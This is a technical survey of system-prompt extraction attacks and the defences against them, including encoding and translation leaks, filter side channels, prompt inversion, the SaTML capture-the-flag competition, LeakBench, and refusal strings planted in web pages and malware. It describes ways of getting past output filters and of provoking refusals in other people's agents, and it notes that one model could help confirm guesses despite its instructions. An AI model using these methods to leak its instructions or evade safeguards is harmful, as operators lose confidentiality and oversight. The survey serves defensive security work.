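*Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested more kinds of transformation, but without an output filter. The researchers wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details and kept the 46 that all seven of their models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, protected against direct requests. They then asked for the same material in four classes of format. The last column below is an inference about what a text-overlap filter would do.

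| Class | What changes | Would an overlap filter match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured formats, such as configuration files | Labels and punctuation surround the text | Often, after normalisation |
| Imitation logs and network messages | The text appears inside a technical record | Often, after normalisation |
| Character-level changes | The spelling of each word | Only after decoding |
| Symbolic alphabets | Every letter becomes a symbol | Only after decoding |

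Structured formats got past the models' refusals most often, in many cases extracting protected material from more than 90% of the prompts. Character-level changes worked less often. This helps the defender, because structured formats leave much of the wording intact. The rates are not comparable with those from 2023, since Sahu and colleagues also counted partial and paraphrased disclosures.

A change of language doesn't always disguise the secret either. Serpa and colleagues used a language other than English in 170 of their 300 successful extractions of a random code. The 300 include extractions from four models released after the researchers had fixed their list. Switching languages helped to overcome the model's refusal, but only exact copies of the code counted as successes, so a simple search for the code would have stopped every one.

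Long instructions are different, because a model can convey them without copying them. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) classed only 2% of the prompts they recovered from 41 commercial models as verbatim and the rest as descriptions of varying detail. Together with GPT-5-mini's paraphrased leaks, this suggests that many leaks now avoid the original wording even when nobody is trying to evade a filter.

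### What a filter can't decide from the reply alone

Suppose a user and a shop's AI assistant agree that "Have a nice day" will stand for "The shop refuses refunds after 30 days." A filter that checks only the reply cannot distinguish this message from an ordinary goodbye.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, turned this idea into a proof. Let P be the set of replies that a filter permits, out of all possible replies up to some length. Let g be a reversible transformation, such as a cipher, and g⁻¹ the step that reverses it. The proof rests on one principle and two assumptions:

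- If a reply x is forbidden, then g(x) is also forbidden for a user who knows g⁻¹, because that user can recover x.
- The model can apply any transformation that the user describes.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

Suppose the filter permits some replies and forbids others. For any permitted reply x and forbidden reply y, some reversible transformation turns y into x, such as one that swaps the two. The model could have applied it, and the user might know how to reverse it, so x might be a disguised copy of y. By the principle above, the filter must forbid x, which contradicts the assumption that it permits x. The filter must therefore permit every reply or none.

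The principle holds for a system prompt, since a translated rule is as useful as the original to anyone who can read it. Users can normally reverse the transformation because they choose it. The assumption about the model is less certain. In 2023, even the largest open model in the five-word experiment failed at a simple cipher, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes, although they expect tools for running code to help. A model can also refuse, which the proof does not cover.

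An operator can avoid the last assumption by using an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request and any code the request describes. Glukhov and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover filters that read both the request and the reply, or filters that use the model's internal activations.

The proof rules out a filter that judges every possible reply correctly, but a filter could still catch most of the leaks users actually attempt. A shop can also forbid replies in unreadable text with little downside, which blocks many of the easiest codes.

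### Assembling the prompt from permitted replies

A user can also get around a filter by collecting several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combining them into something the filter would have blocked. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt, and giving the filter more context doesn't solve it. In their example, a user assembles a tool for stealing passwords by separately requesting an email that asks someone to download a file, a program that records keystrokes, and a program that sends a file elsewhere.

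Glukhov and colleagues accept that the attack is often impractical, because the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. For example, getting every letter of the alphabet from a model doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text they want to spell.

This limitation protects a system prompt less well than a complex program, because a prompt's pieces are mostly plain sentences, and many are useful on their own. Someone who learns a shop's refund rule in one conversation and its discount limit in another can use both without knowing their original order.

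In the worst case, a whole prompt can still leak through a filter that permits only two different replies. The user and the model treat one reply as 0 and the other as 1. Each exchange then reveals one bit, so the time needed depends on the length of the secret. A 2,000-word prompt has about 12,000 characters, or 96,000 bits at eight bits per character, and would take more than two and a half years to leak at 100 replies a day. A 16-character password needs only 128 replies, which would take less than two days at the same rate.

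### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

Some attacks work without any reply that leaks the instructions. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) presents output2prompt, which reconstructs a prompt from ordinary answers. The attack collects 64 short answers to four questions about the assistant and feeds them to a model trained on pairs of prompts and answers. PromptKeeper's designers later included output2prompt in their tests.

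The attack is cheap. The reconstruction model has only 222 million parameters, and training it took about four hours on one graphics card. The researchers trained it on 25,000 prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real GPT Store applications. They then tested it on three collections without further training:

| Test prompts | Similarity in meaning (0–100) | Overlap in words (0–100) | Judged likely to produce similar replies |
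|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 in the same way | 98.1 | 73.8 | 99.0% |
| Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts | 83.9 | 28.8 | 77.2% |
| Real GPT Store prompts | 89.9 | 37.6 | 65.5% |

The first row is the easiest test because its prompts come from the same source as the training data. The last row is the most relevant to operators, but it covers only 29 prompts, so 65.5% is 19 of them. GPT-4o made the judgements in the last column, and Zhang and colleagues describe these scores as noisy. The similarity scores also need caution because, in another of their tests, reconstructed user prompts averaged 84.2 for similarity, but GPT-4o judged only 43.8% of them likely to produce similar replies.

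A reconstruction can reveal enough to copy the general idea of an application and still miss what its operator most wants to protect. The reconstructed prompts were about 200 tokens long whatever the length of the original, even when the originals averaged 433, so a prompt of several thousand tokens would lose most of its detail. Zhang and colleagues also say the method may not recover worked examples exactly and misses behaviour triggered by a keyword the user doesn't know. The codename Heron would stay secret unless the assistant used it in ordinary answers.

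An output filter can do little about this attack because each answer is one the operator wants customers to receive. Even regenerating replies, as PromptKeeper does, only weakened the attack.

### The stop as a signal

A filter that compares replies with hidden text reveals something about that text whenever it acts. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that blocked code matching its training data. A passage that Copilot wrote only with the filter off was probably in the training data, while a passage it wrote with the filter on was not.

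The researchers tested code that programmers had added to a popular project at different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could still write all the tested code added after October 2021, so its training data probably ended around then, which matches the cutoff of other OpenAI models.

In a separate experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues used the same kind of signal to recover hundreds of private cryptographic keys from a language model's training data. They started from text they knew came before a key, tested possible continuations and kept those the filter blocked. The method can recover keys the model never memorised, because the information comes from the filter.

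These experiments were about training data, but a system prompt can leak in the same way, as the missing replies about the email assistant's word limit showed. A blocklist has the same weakness. If an assistant answers questions about storks and egrets but always stops when answering questions about herons, the user can infer that "Heron" is on the list.

A blocklist of single words is the easiest filter to exploit by guessing, because the user has to guess only one word. A five-word overlap filter requires five consecutive words, but someone who already knows four of them can test candidates for the fifth. This is easy when the missing word is a number with few plausible values, such as the 30 in "refunds only within 30 days". A random canary string is safe in practice because nobody can guess it. Streaming makes guessing easier, since the place where the reply stops suggests which words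 triggered the filter.

The signal is also unreliable, because a network fault or a different filter may stop a reply, and a model may fail to write a passage for reasons unrelated to the filter. The researchers reduced this second problem by making the passage the most likely continuation. Comparing replies with the filter on and off also helped with Copilot, although they say their attack doesn't depend on it. Operators should still prevent users from turning the filter on or off.

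The model can also confirm a guess even when there is no filter. Serpa and colleagues used a system prompt to tell each model not to confirm or deny guesses about the code, but they report that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro behaved in a way that could help an attacker extract the code indirectly.

Operators can make stops less informative by using the same message for every kind of refusal. This hides which check failed, but users can still see that the output was stopped, and can notice a pattern if they repeat the test with similar sentences.

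### What an operator can do

A filter that checks only the surface text of a reply can miss an encoded leak, because the user decodes the reply after the filter has checked it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes this weakness for encoded requests, which are also decoded only after filtering. To catch encoded leaks, a filter can remove inserted symbols, try decoding the text with common methods and search each result for the system prompt's wording.

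A filter can try to decode a reply from any one encoding with little computation, but users can combine encodings. If the filter tries ten encodings, it has to check 100 versions of a reply that was encoded twice and 1,000 versions of one that was encoded three times. It will also miss a code that the user has just invented.

The operator could instead block any text that the filter can't read. That would suit a shop's assistant, which has no reason to write encoded text, but a general assistant has to handle it. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a safety filter that checks requests to AI agents, pairs examples of disguised attacks with harmless counterparts, such as a question about why web addresses contain codes for spaces.

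Decoding doesn't help much with translation, because translating a reply back into the language of the prompt rarely restores five consecutive words exactly. The filter has to compare meaning instead, for instance with a second language model. Sahu and colleagues used such a model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score their experiment. They also gave it the request, told it to count paraphrases and encoded text as leaks, and compared a sample of its decisions with human labels. An operator could run a similar check on live replies, but would have to measure how often it blocks harmless ones.

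Limits on repeated attempts work best against attacks that need many replies. They can make it impractical to extract a long prompt one bit at a time, and they slow down users who test guesses against the filter. They do almost nothing against output2prompt, which needs only four questions. Per-account limits are also weak if users can open new accounts freely, and monitoring across turns can't connect separate conversations unless the operator knows they come from the same person.

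Simple filters still deter casual users. Someone who asks for the instructions out of curiosity will often get a refusal and give up, whereas getting them in a transformed form takes some knowledge and a way to reverse the change. This deterrence is useful if the operator mainly wants to avoid embarrassing screenshots, but much less useful if the prompt's value depends on secrecy, because one persistent user can extract the text and publish it.

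## Replies stopped by mistake, and stops provoked on purpose

A false stop happens when a filter cuts off or replaces a reply that disclosed nothing confidential. False stops can easily outnumber correct ones, because very few replies leak. Outsiders can also cause them deliberately by putting filter-triggering text where an assistant will read it.

### Why most stops can be mistakes

Suppose an assistant sends 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 100 leak the system prompt. A filter that catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other replies stops 95 leaks and about 1,000 harmless replies. Only about 9% of its stops are correct. In general, the share of correct stops is:

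πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of replies that leak, c is the share of leaks the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless replies it flags. If 1% of replies leaked, about 91% of the same filter's stops would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of leaking and harmless replies, the figure would be 99.9%, so a filter can do nearly perfectly in such a test even if most of its stops in service are wrong.

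An operator who treated every stop as an attack would therefore count about 1,100 attacks a day instead of 100. Automatically suspending users after a stop would be worse, since it would punish about ten harmless users for each one who had provoked a leak.

The operator can reduce false stops by requiring a longer matching phrase. The next table uses invented rates for the same million replies.

| Words that must match | Leaks caught | Harmless replies flagged | Leaks stopped | False stops | Correct stops |
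|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 12 | 60% | 0.001% | 60 | 10 | 86% |

Lengthening the blocked phrases from five words to eight lets through 15 more leaks and avoids 900 false stops, or 60 for each extra leak. Lengthening them from eight words to twelve avoids only 4.5 false stops for each extra leak. Raising a classifier's threshold also lets through more leaks and reduces false stops.

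The right setting depends on how much harm a leak does compared with a false stop. If all 100 leaks disclose the same prompt, the 15 extra leaks that the five-word filter catches may protect very little, because five still get out. Catching those 15 matters more if most leaks are fragments, or if each customer has a different prompt.

Low false-stop rates are also hard to verify. If a filter flags none of 1,000 harmless replies in a test, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 false stops a day for a service that sends a million replies a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless replies with no stops. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its improved system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra stops a day at the same volume.

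### The harmless replies most at risk

False stops don't fall evenly on users. A rate of 0.1% across all replies may hide a much higher one for people doing certain kinds of work. Four kinds of reply are especially exposed:

- **Answers about prompt writing.** Sample prompts share stock sentences and tag names with real ones.
- **Code with tags.** This matters mainly for filters with markup triggers.
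- **Quotations the user supplied.** A customer may paste an email from the shop that quotes its refund rule and ask for a translation or a clearer version. The reply may then repeat the rule's exact words.
- **Common phrases that also occur in the prompt.** Greetings, legal disclaimers and offers of further help can match by chance, and the assistant may use them hundreds of times a day.

When a reply quotes the user, the filter can ignore any matching sequence that also appears in the user's message. The user already has that text, so repeating it discloses almost nothing. This also makes it harder to test guesses about the prompt by asking the assistant to repeat them and seeing whether the reply stops. The filter still has to check the rest of the reply, since the model might continue the quotation with text the user didn't supply.

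A test of the filter should include plenty of these replies. A random sample of a shop's traffic might contain almost no programming questions, so it would be little help in predicting what happens when a programmer starts using the assistant.

### Names that ended ChatGPT conversations

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) describes how the assistant broke off partway through an answer, erased the text already on screen and displayed an error message. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that the chat then ended and users had to open a new one.

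404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research centre that Zittrain co-founded, quotes him describing the result as "cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death". Social media users soon found three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

*Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or in its test site for developers, which suggests that the block was in the software around the model. Ars Technica concluded that it was a hard-coded filter on the model's output, and the erased text is consistent with this. But 404 Media reported that a chat ended if "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in the user's message, so ChatGPT may have checked input as well.

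OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. It told The New York Times that the tool had flagged the name to protect privacy, and that the company had fixed the fault (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). The other names still ended conversations at the time, and OpenAI declined to comment on individual cases.

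Some of the blocks probably began with complaints about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been to prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the claims, and Ars Technica first encountered the block on his name a few months later. ChatGPT had also invented accusations against Turley. But Mark Walters did sue OpenAI for defamation, and his name caused no stop. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block.

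This block shows how a phrase-triggered stop can go wrong in a major assistant, although it did not protect confidential instructions. Many people share the name David Mayer, and Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student of that name could not get help sorting a class list. Users also learned part of the blocklist from the stops, finding six names within a few days.

Someone other than the user could also provoke a stop. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in an image of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who hadn't noticed the name would not have known why. Ars Technica suggested that website owners could likewise keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to the text.

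### Anthropic's test string

A stopped reply is an annoyance in a chat window, but it can prevent an automated task from being done at all. The best-documented example involves a string that Anthropic published in a September 2025 version of its guide to refusals. The string made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their applications responded.

The string was a sensible testing tool, but it worked wherever it appeared in the model's input, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. Anyone who could add text to a web page, support ticket, log file or shared chat could therefore stop an assistant that read it. If the application kept the string in the conversation history, every later request would fail too.

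clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, gives an account of one such attack. The post appears under the name of an AI agent built on Claude, which ran on a schedule and regularly fetched its own talk page on Wikipedia. Someone put the string on that page with a comment about testing a "killswitch", and the agent's runs began ending without an error message.

The logs recorded usage policy violations, so the agent's maintainers first suspected the task it was doing. They removed its Wikipedia task, but the runs kept failing, apparently because the string was still in the saved context. Finding the cause took 12 hours. They fixed the problem by clearing that context and replacing the string in any new text before it reached the model. This is a single account by the affected party, but the persistent failure matches Frichette's explanation.

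Other people used the string to keep Claude away from their work. The blogger Aphyr, tired of AI-generated spam, added it to every page of his site. In his tests, it worked only where the page marked it as code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the new one. This made the string less reliable on the web than in text that an application passed directly to the model.

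The string no longer works. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026, and a version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* from that month no longer includes the string. Developers can still test how they handle refusals with a stand-in for Anthropic's service that returns one.

### Provoked stops without a reserved string

Retiring the string removed an easy and predictable trigger, but outsiders can still provoke a classifier with text that looks dangerous. In June 2026 this happened with Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a sample that began with text resembling classified documents about weapons. The attacker wanted an AI scanner to refuse the whole file before it could report the malware further down.

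Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Every Claude setup blocked the analysis. Gemini's API blocked it too, but its chatbot identified the malware, as did ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model. In some blocked cases, the safety filter erased the answer after the model had begun to describe the suspicious code, so the scan failed even though the model could do the job. These were informal tests of particular configurations, which vendors may since have changed.

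*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of the same technique. The provocative text was in a JavaScript comment, which doesn't run, so it didn't affect the malware. It also didn't affect conventional scanners that look for known patterns or suspicious behaviour.

Text can trigger a safety classifier without looking dangerous to a person. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) started with harmful requests and had a program repeatedly replace or delete parts of them. The program favoured short versions that no longer resembled the original but that a safety classifier still flagged. Inserting the resulting strings of about 30 characters into harmless requests made Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier, block more than 97% of those requests.

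That figure assumes an attacker who could read the classifier's internal parameters and insert text into other people's requests. The classifier also checked inputs for harmful content, rather than outputs for leaks. A leak classifier could have the same weakness, particularly if the operator uses a public model, but the experiment didn't test one.

Phrase-based leak filters are easier to trigger once the prompt has leaked. An outsider can copy a sentence from the leaked text into a document, and an assistant that quotes the document will set off the filter. The filter can avoid this by ignoring matches that also appear in the document, just as it can ignore text from the user's message. It should do so only for documents the user can already read, because otherwise it could let confidential text through.

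### Treating a stop as unfinished work

Suppose a shop uses a model to sort complaints, and one complaint contains text that provokes a refusal. If the software treats the missing answer as "no action needed", nobody deals with that customer. A fraudster could provoke a refusal on purpose to get past a check that treats a missing answer as approval.

Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* explains why such a stop is easy to overlook. In many automated systems, the model chooses which tools to run next. If it stops at the first step, no tool runs and the system collects no evidence, but the record can look like a normal completion. Olejnik recommends marking the item "assessment incomplete" and trying another method that doesn't depend on the same model call.

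The way a service reports refusals can also make them harder to recognise. Anthropic lists a refused request in a batch as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, its service for running agents, a refused turn can carry the stop reason `end_turn`, which usually means the model finished normally, so developers also have to check the separate `stop_details` field. An operator's own leak filter can avoid this problem by sending the application a distinct internal code, even if users see the same message for every refusal.

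Several precautions limit the damage:

- **Remove known triggers.** Software can delete or replace reserved strings in web pages, documents and tool results before they enter the prompt. This works only for strings the operator knows about.
- **Separate the items.** If one request covers 200 complaints, one trigger can stop them all. With a request for each complaint, the other 199 go through.
- **Clean the history before retrying,** as after any other refusal.
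- **Watch for sudden increases.** An alert on the refusal rate could have shortened the 12-hour search in clawtom's case.

Retrying on another Claude model may help when a classifier stops a reply by mistake, but it might not have helped with the malware, since every Claude setup Cohen tried blocked the file. He recommends sending such files to conventional analysis, an isolated test environment or a person, and treating text designed to manipulate the scanner as a warning sign in itself.

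An attacker can fill the human review queue and delay genuine customers by submitting hundreds of complaints that contain a trigger. The operator can limit how many items each sender adds to the queue and use simple rules to sort the rest by urgency before a person reads them.

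## How the layers work together

Each extra check costs money and adds its own false stops, so it is worth having only if it catches leaks that the other layers miss. Whether it does depends largely on what information each layer has.

| Layer | What it works from | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets out of the prompt | The operator's decision, before any request arrives | Instructions the model needs |
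| Telling the model not to disclose | The whole conversation and its meaning | Requests that persuade the model |
| Screening requests | The user's message, before the model replies | Harmless-looking requests |
| Phrase and overlap filters | The exact wording of the reply and the prompt | Paraphrases, translations, encoded text |
| Output classifier | The reply's meaning or token probabilities | Leaks unlike the examples used to build it |
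| Monitoring repeated attempts | A series of requests from one user | Leaks in the first few requests, or spread over several accounts |

Only the first layer works with certainty. If a shop moves its supplier's password to a server that the model can't read, no reply can contain it. Among the other layers, a change to one can weaken another. For example, a model told never to quote its prompt might paraphrase it instead, and a phrase filter would then miss a leak it would otherwise have caught.

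### The arithmetic of combined layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of leak attempts. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts get through. If two of them always miss the same attempts, the pair is no better than a single layer, and 1% get through. The difference becomes large when a user makes 100 independent attempts:

| How the misses overlap | Attempts that get through | Chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts |
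|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 0.1% | 10% |
| Two always miss together | 1% | 63% |
| All three always miss together | 10% | Over 99.9% |

Real layers usually miss some of the same leaks, but not all. A five-word overlap filter and a canary check both miss paraphrases, so adding the canary check to the filter gives little extra protection. A classifier that judges meaning should share fewer of the filter's misses, although one trained mainly on English may also miss a translated leak.

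An operator adding a layer needs to know what share it would catch of the leaks that earlier layers miss. If the first layer misses 10% of attempts, and the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, 2.5% get through. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak is then 92%, even if the second and third layers each caught 90% of attempts when tested alone.

False stops add up across layers. If three layers each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and they flag different ones, together they stop about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. If all three flag the same exchanges, they stop only 1,000.

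The operator could also act only when at least two layers agree. If the layers' errors were independent, this would cut false stops to about three in a million but let through 2.8% of leak attempts instead of 0.1%. As a compromise, the operator could stop a reply immediately if it contains an exact match for a password, and check another layer when a classifier's score is borderline.

### The 2024 SaTML competition

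A 2024 competition at SaTML, an academic conference on machine-learning security, tested combined layers. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams tried to protect a random six-character secret in the system prompts of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B. Both models are several generations old, so the results are an outdated measure of how easily assistants leak.

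A defence could have three parts, each at most 512 characters long:

- a defence prompt, added to the system prompt after the secret
- a Python filter, which could read the conversation, the reply and the secret
- a language-model filter, which could read the reply, the secret and the user's last message

The defenders chose the order of the filters and could leave either out. To exclude defences that refused everything, the organisers tested each assistant on samples from two question-answering benchmarks and held conversations with it. They accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences.

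The attackers could practise without limit on copies containing other secrets. In the scored phase, they had ten guesses at each secret and lost points for every chat they started.

Each of the 44 defences failed at least once. Of the 163 registered teams, 35 broke at least one defence, and 5,461 of 137,063 chats (4%) produced a correct secret.

The defences were weaker than that 4% suggests. Teams got the secret at least once in 610 of the 1,186 cases (51%) where a team attacked a particular defence. They averaged 116 chats per defence, including practice. If every chat had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 116 would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure was lower, probably because some teams made only a few attempts and others kept repeating an approach that didn't work on that defence.

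The three winning defence teams put decoy secrets in the prompt and used Python filters to look for the real secret in altered forms. Two of them also changed the capitalisation of replies so that a leaked secret would be incomplete. One of these two, Hestia, used the language-model filter only to restore normal capitals, because the filter made unwanted edits when given more complicated instructions.

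The best attackers worked out what each filter changed and had the model write the secret in a form the filter didn't change. They also learned to recognise the decoys. Some filters changed the reply only when it contained the true secret, so an attacker could confirm a guess without using one of the ten allowed.

A model that follows instructions better can make a filter less effective. Six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, although Hestia found GPT-3.5 harder to persuade. Once persuaded, GPT-3.5 could encode the secret well enough to pass the filters, whereas Llama-2 usually changed it only slightly, so the filters could still catch it.

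Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. About 15% of successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that tests with a single message are inadequate.

This result is discouraging because a short secret that the defender knows exactly should be the easiest thing to filter. But the defenders had only 512 characters for each part of their defence and couldn't change a filter after seeing how attackers got past it. A real operator can write longer defences, revise filters after a successful attack, and suspend accounts after repeated attempts.

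### LeakBench

LeakBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in June 2026, tests defences one at a time and also measures how they affect ordinary replies. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections and about 5,000 harmless requests. The researchers tested three small open models with 200 extraction requests each, drawn from three sources:

- requests that security communities had shared
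- handcrafted methods from earlier research
- requests that PLeak, an automated attack, had optimised

Four of the seven defences add text to the system prompt: irrelevant words, a long meaningless prefix, a decoy prompt, or a limit on how much the model may quote. The fifth, PromptKeeper, uses a statistical test to identify suspected leaks and replaces them. The last two, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the readable prompt with numbers that should make the model behave the same way.

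GPT-4.1 scored the results from 1 to 10. Each cell below gives the leakage score first (lower is better), then the usefulness of ordinary replies (higher is better).

| Defence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 5.37 / 7.24 | 6.02 / 7.13 | 5.40 / 6.00 |
| Meaningless prefix | 5.66 / 7.40 | 5.63 / 7.42 | 5.67 / 6.26 |
| Decoy prompt | 5.51 / 7.11 | 6.20 / 7.21 | 5.25 / 6.30 |
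| Limit on quoting | 6.08 / 7.63 | 7.09 / 7.59 | 6.39 / 7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | Not applicable |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |

Two other measures show much the same trade-off. The similarity in meaning between the leaked text and the real prompt, normally between 0 and 1, was 0.61–0.75 for the added texts, 0.31–0.57 for PromptKeeper and 0.14–0.33 for the two replacements. GPT-4.1 rated how closely ordinary replies matched those of the undefended assistant, giving the added texts 6.59–7.27 out of 10 and the other defences 4.49–5.82.

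The results table has no row for an undefended model, so it doesn't show how much the added texts helped. In a separate comparison, an ordinary instruction not to disclose the prompt had leakage scores of 4.73, 6.14 and 5.76 on the three models, so the more elaborate additions were no clear improvement. The scores also pool the three kinds of attack, and none of the seven defences is a phrase or overlap filter.

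PromptKeeper did worse in this independent test than its designers' results suggested. It reduced leakage considerably on Llama-2 and Mistral, but on Llama-3.1 it did about as well as a meaningless prefix. It also made ordinary replies much less useful on all three models.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to false stops. PromptKeeper assumes that the average log-likelihoods of harmless replies lie close together, but replies to open-ended requests vary widely. In the earlier invented example, the 5% setting flagged 8.8% of harmless replies. If the log-likelihoods of those replies were three times as spread out, the same cutoff would flag about a third of them.

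The replacement replies probably lowered the score further, because they follow a dummy prompt and the score partly measures how well a reply follows the real prompt.

### Defences that change the prompt

PromptObfuscation starts with random numbers in place of the system prompt, then adjusts them until the model's answers to a set of sample requests match its answers under the real prompt. An attacker who extracted the replacement would not get readable instructions. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the replacement consistently matched the original on eight measures of similarity between replies. One attack recovered individual words but no meaningful text, and it required access to the model's internals and the replacement itself.

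The difference from the LeakBench scores probably comes from what the sample requests cover. If none of them is about a refund after 30 days, the process has no example from which to build that rule into the replacement. When Yang and colleagues tried PromptObfuscation in three working applications, it preserved the behaviour of one that played a character but substantially damaged one with many complex rules.

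SysVec has a similar weakness. It also learns from sample answers, but adds the numbers it learns inside the model's intermediate layers. Nayan and colleagues describe ProxyPrompt as replacing the prompt with an optimised substitute.

Yang and colleagues designed AREA to avoid this loss. It keeps the readable prompt and an instruction not to disclose it, then adds a short sequence of trained numbers that increases the model's attention to that instruction. On LeakBench, its leakage scores were 1.57, 1.40 and 2.06, and its usefulness scores were 6.53, 7.13 and 6.27. These scores show the best overall balance between leakage and usefulness in the comparison, though the same team built AREA and the benchmark.

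AREA weakened when the researchers gave an automated attacker help that a real one wouldn't have. They compared its results with the true prompt and kept the most successful requests. After 90 rounds, the results' similarity in meaning to the prompt had reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases.

Training AREA took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end graphics card, compared with 12–39 minutes for the two replacements. The operator has to repeat the training whenever the prompt changes, and normally needs access to the model's internals. This suits companies that host their own model, but not those that rent a closed model through an API.

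These methods all aim to preserve ordinary answers, so an attack that reconstructs the prompt from those answers could still work.

### Watching for repeated attempts

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for users who keep rephrasing the same request. It reads only the requests, so it works with any model and doesn't need a copy of the system prompt.

AdvGuard first scores each request separately and can block an obvious extraction attempt. It then links each remaining request to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. A user who keeps rewording one question therefore produces a growing cluster, while unrelated questions stay unlinked.

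Once a cluster contains 30 requests, AdvGuard adds up the similarities on the cluster's links and tests whether the total is unusually high. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links to distinguish extraction from harmless repetition, such as a user revising an essay. If the network classifies the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The researchers mixed attacks from four automated tools with harmless requests, so that attacks made up about 10% of the total. AdvGuard caught 91–100% of the attacks and wrongly blocked at most 3.4% of the harmless requests. When the harmless requests came from longer conversations, it caught every attack and wrongly blocked 1.3–3.4%.

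Scoring requests one at a time caught 69% of the attacks in the tests with longer conversations and at least 95% in another test, so its success depends heavily on the kind of request. Also using the cluster totals, which consider several requests together, caught all the attacks in the longer conversations. On one collection of real conversations, the neural network then reduced wrongly blocked requests from 6.7% to 3.2%.

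Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard and other defences against PLeak and LeakAgent, the adaptive attacks that had recovered much of the prompt despite a text filter. The table gives the range of results across four small open models, with overlap measured by ROUGE-L (0 to 1).

| Defence | Prompts reconstructed exactly | Overlap with the real prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.91–0.98 |
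| Instructions before and after the user's message | 22–93% | 0.68–0.92 |
| Filter that removes prompt text | 0–19% | 0.34–0.66 |
| PromptObfuscation | 0–4% | 0.13–0.61 |
| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0.12–0.37 |
| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.12–0.52 |

PromptKeeper reduced leakage at least as well as AdvGuard in most of these tests, but the comparison didn't measure PromptKeeper's effect on ordinary replies. Since AdvGuard checks requests and PromptKeeper checks replies, they may miss different attacks. The researchers tested them separately, so the results don't show how often an attack would get past both.

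AdvGuard wrongly blocked 3.4% of harmless requests in a collection of school maths problems, perhaps because the problems resemble one another. This was the highest rate measured, and at that rate AdvGuard would wrongly block about 34,000 of a million harmless requests. On several other collections, it wrongly blocked none.

The attacks also suited this method, since automated tools tend to produce many similar requests. A person who gets the prompt on the third attempt doesn't produce a cluster of 30. AdvGuard can't connect requests from different accounts either. Few users would notice its average delay of 33 milliseconds.

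### Whether to keep the prompt secret

If operators follow OWASP's advice not to rely on a secret system prompt, a filter is a useful extra layer, and the application remains safe when the filter fails.

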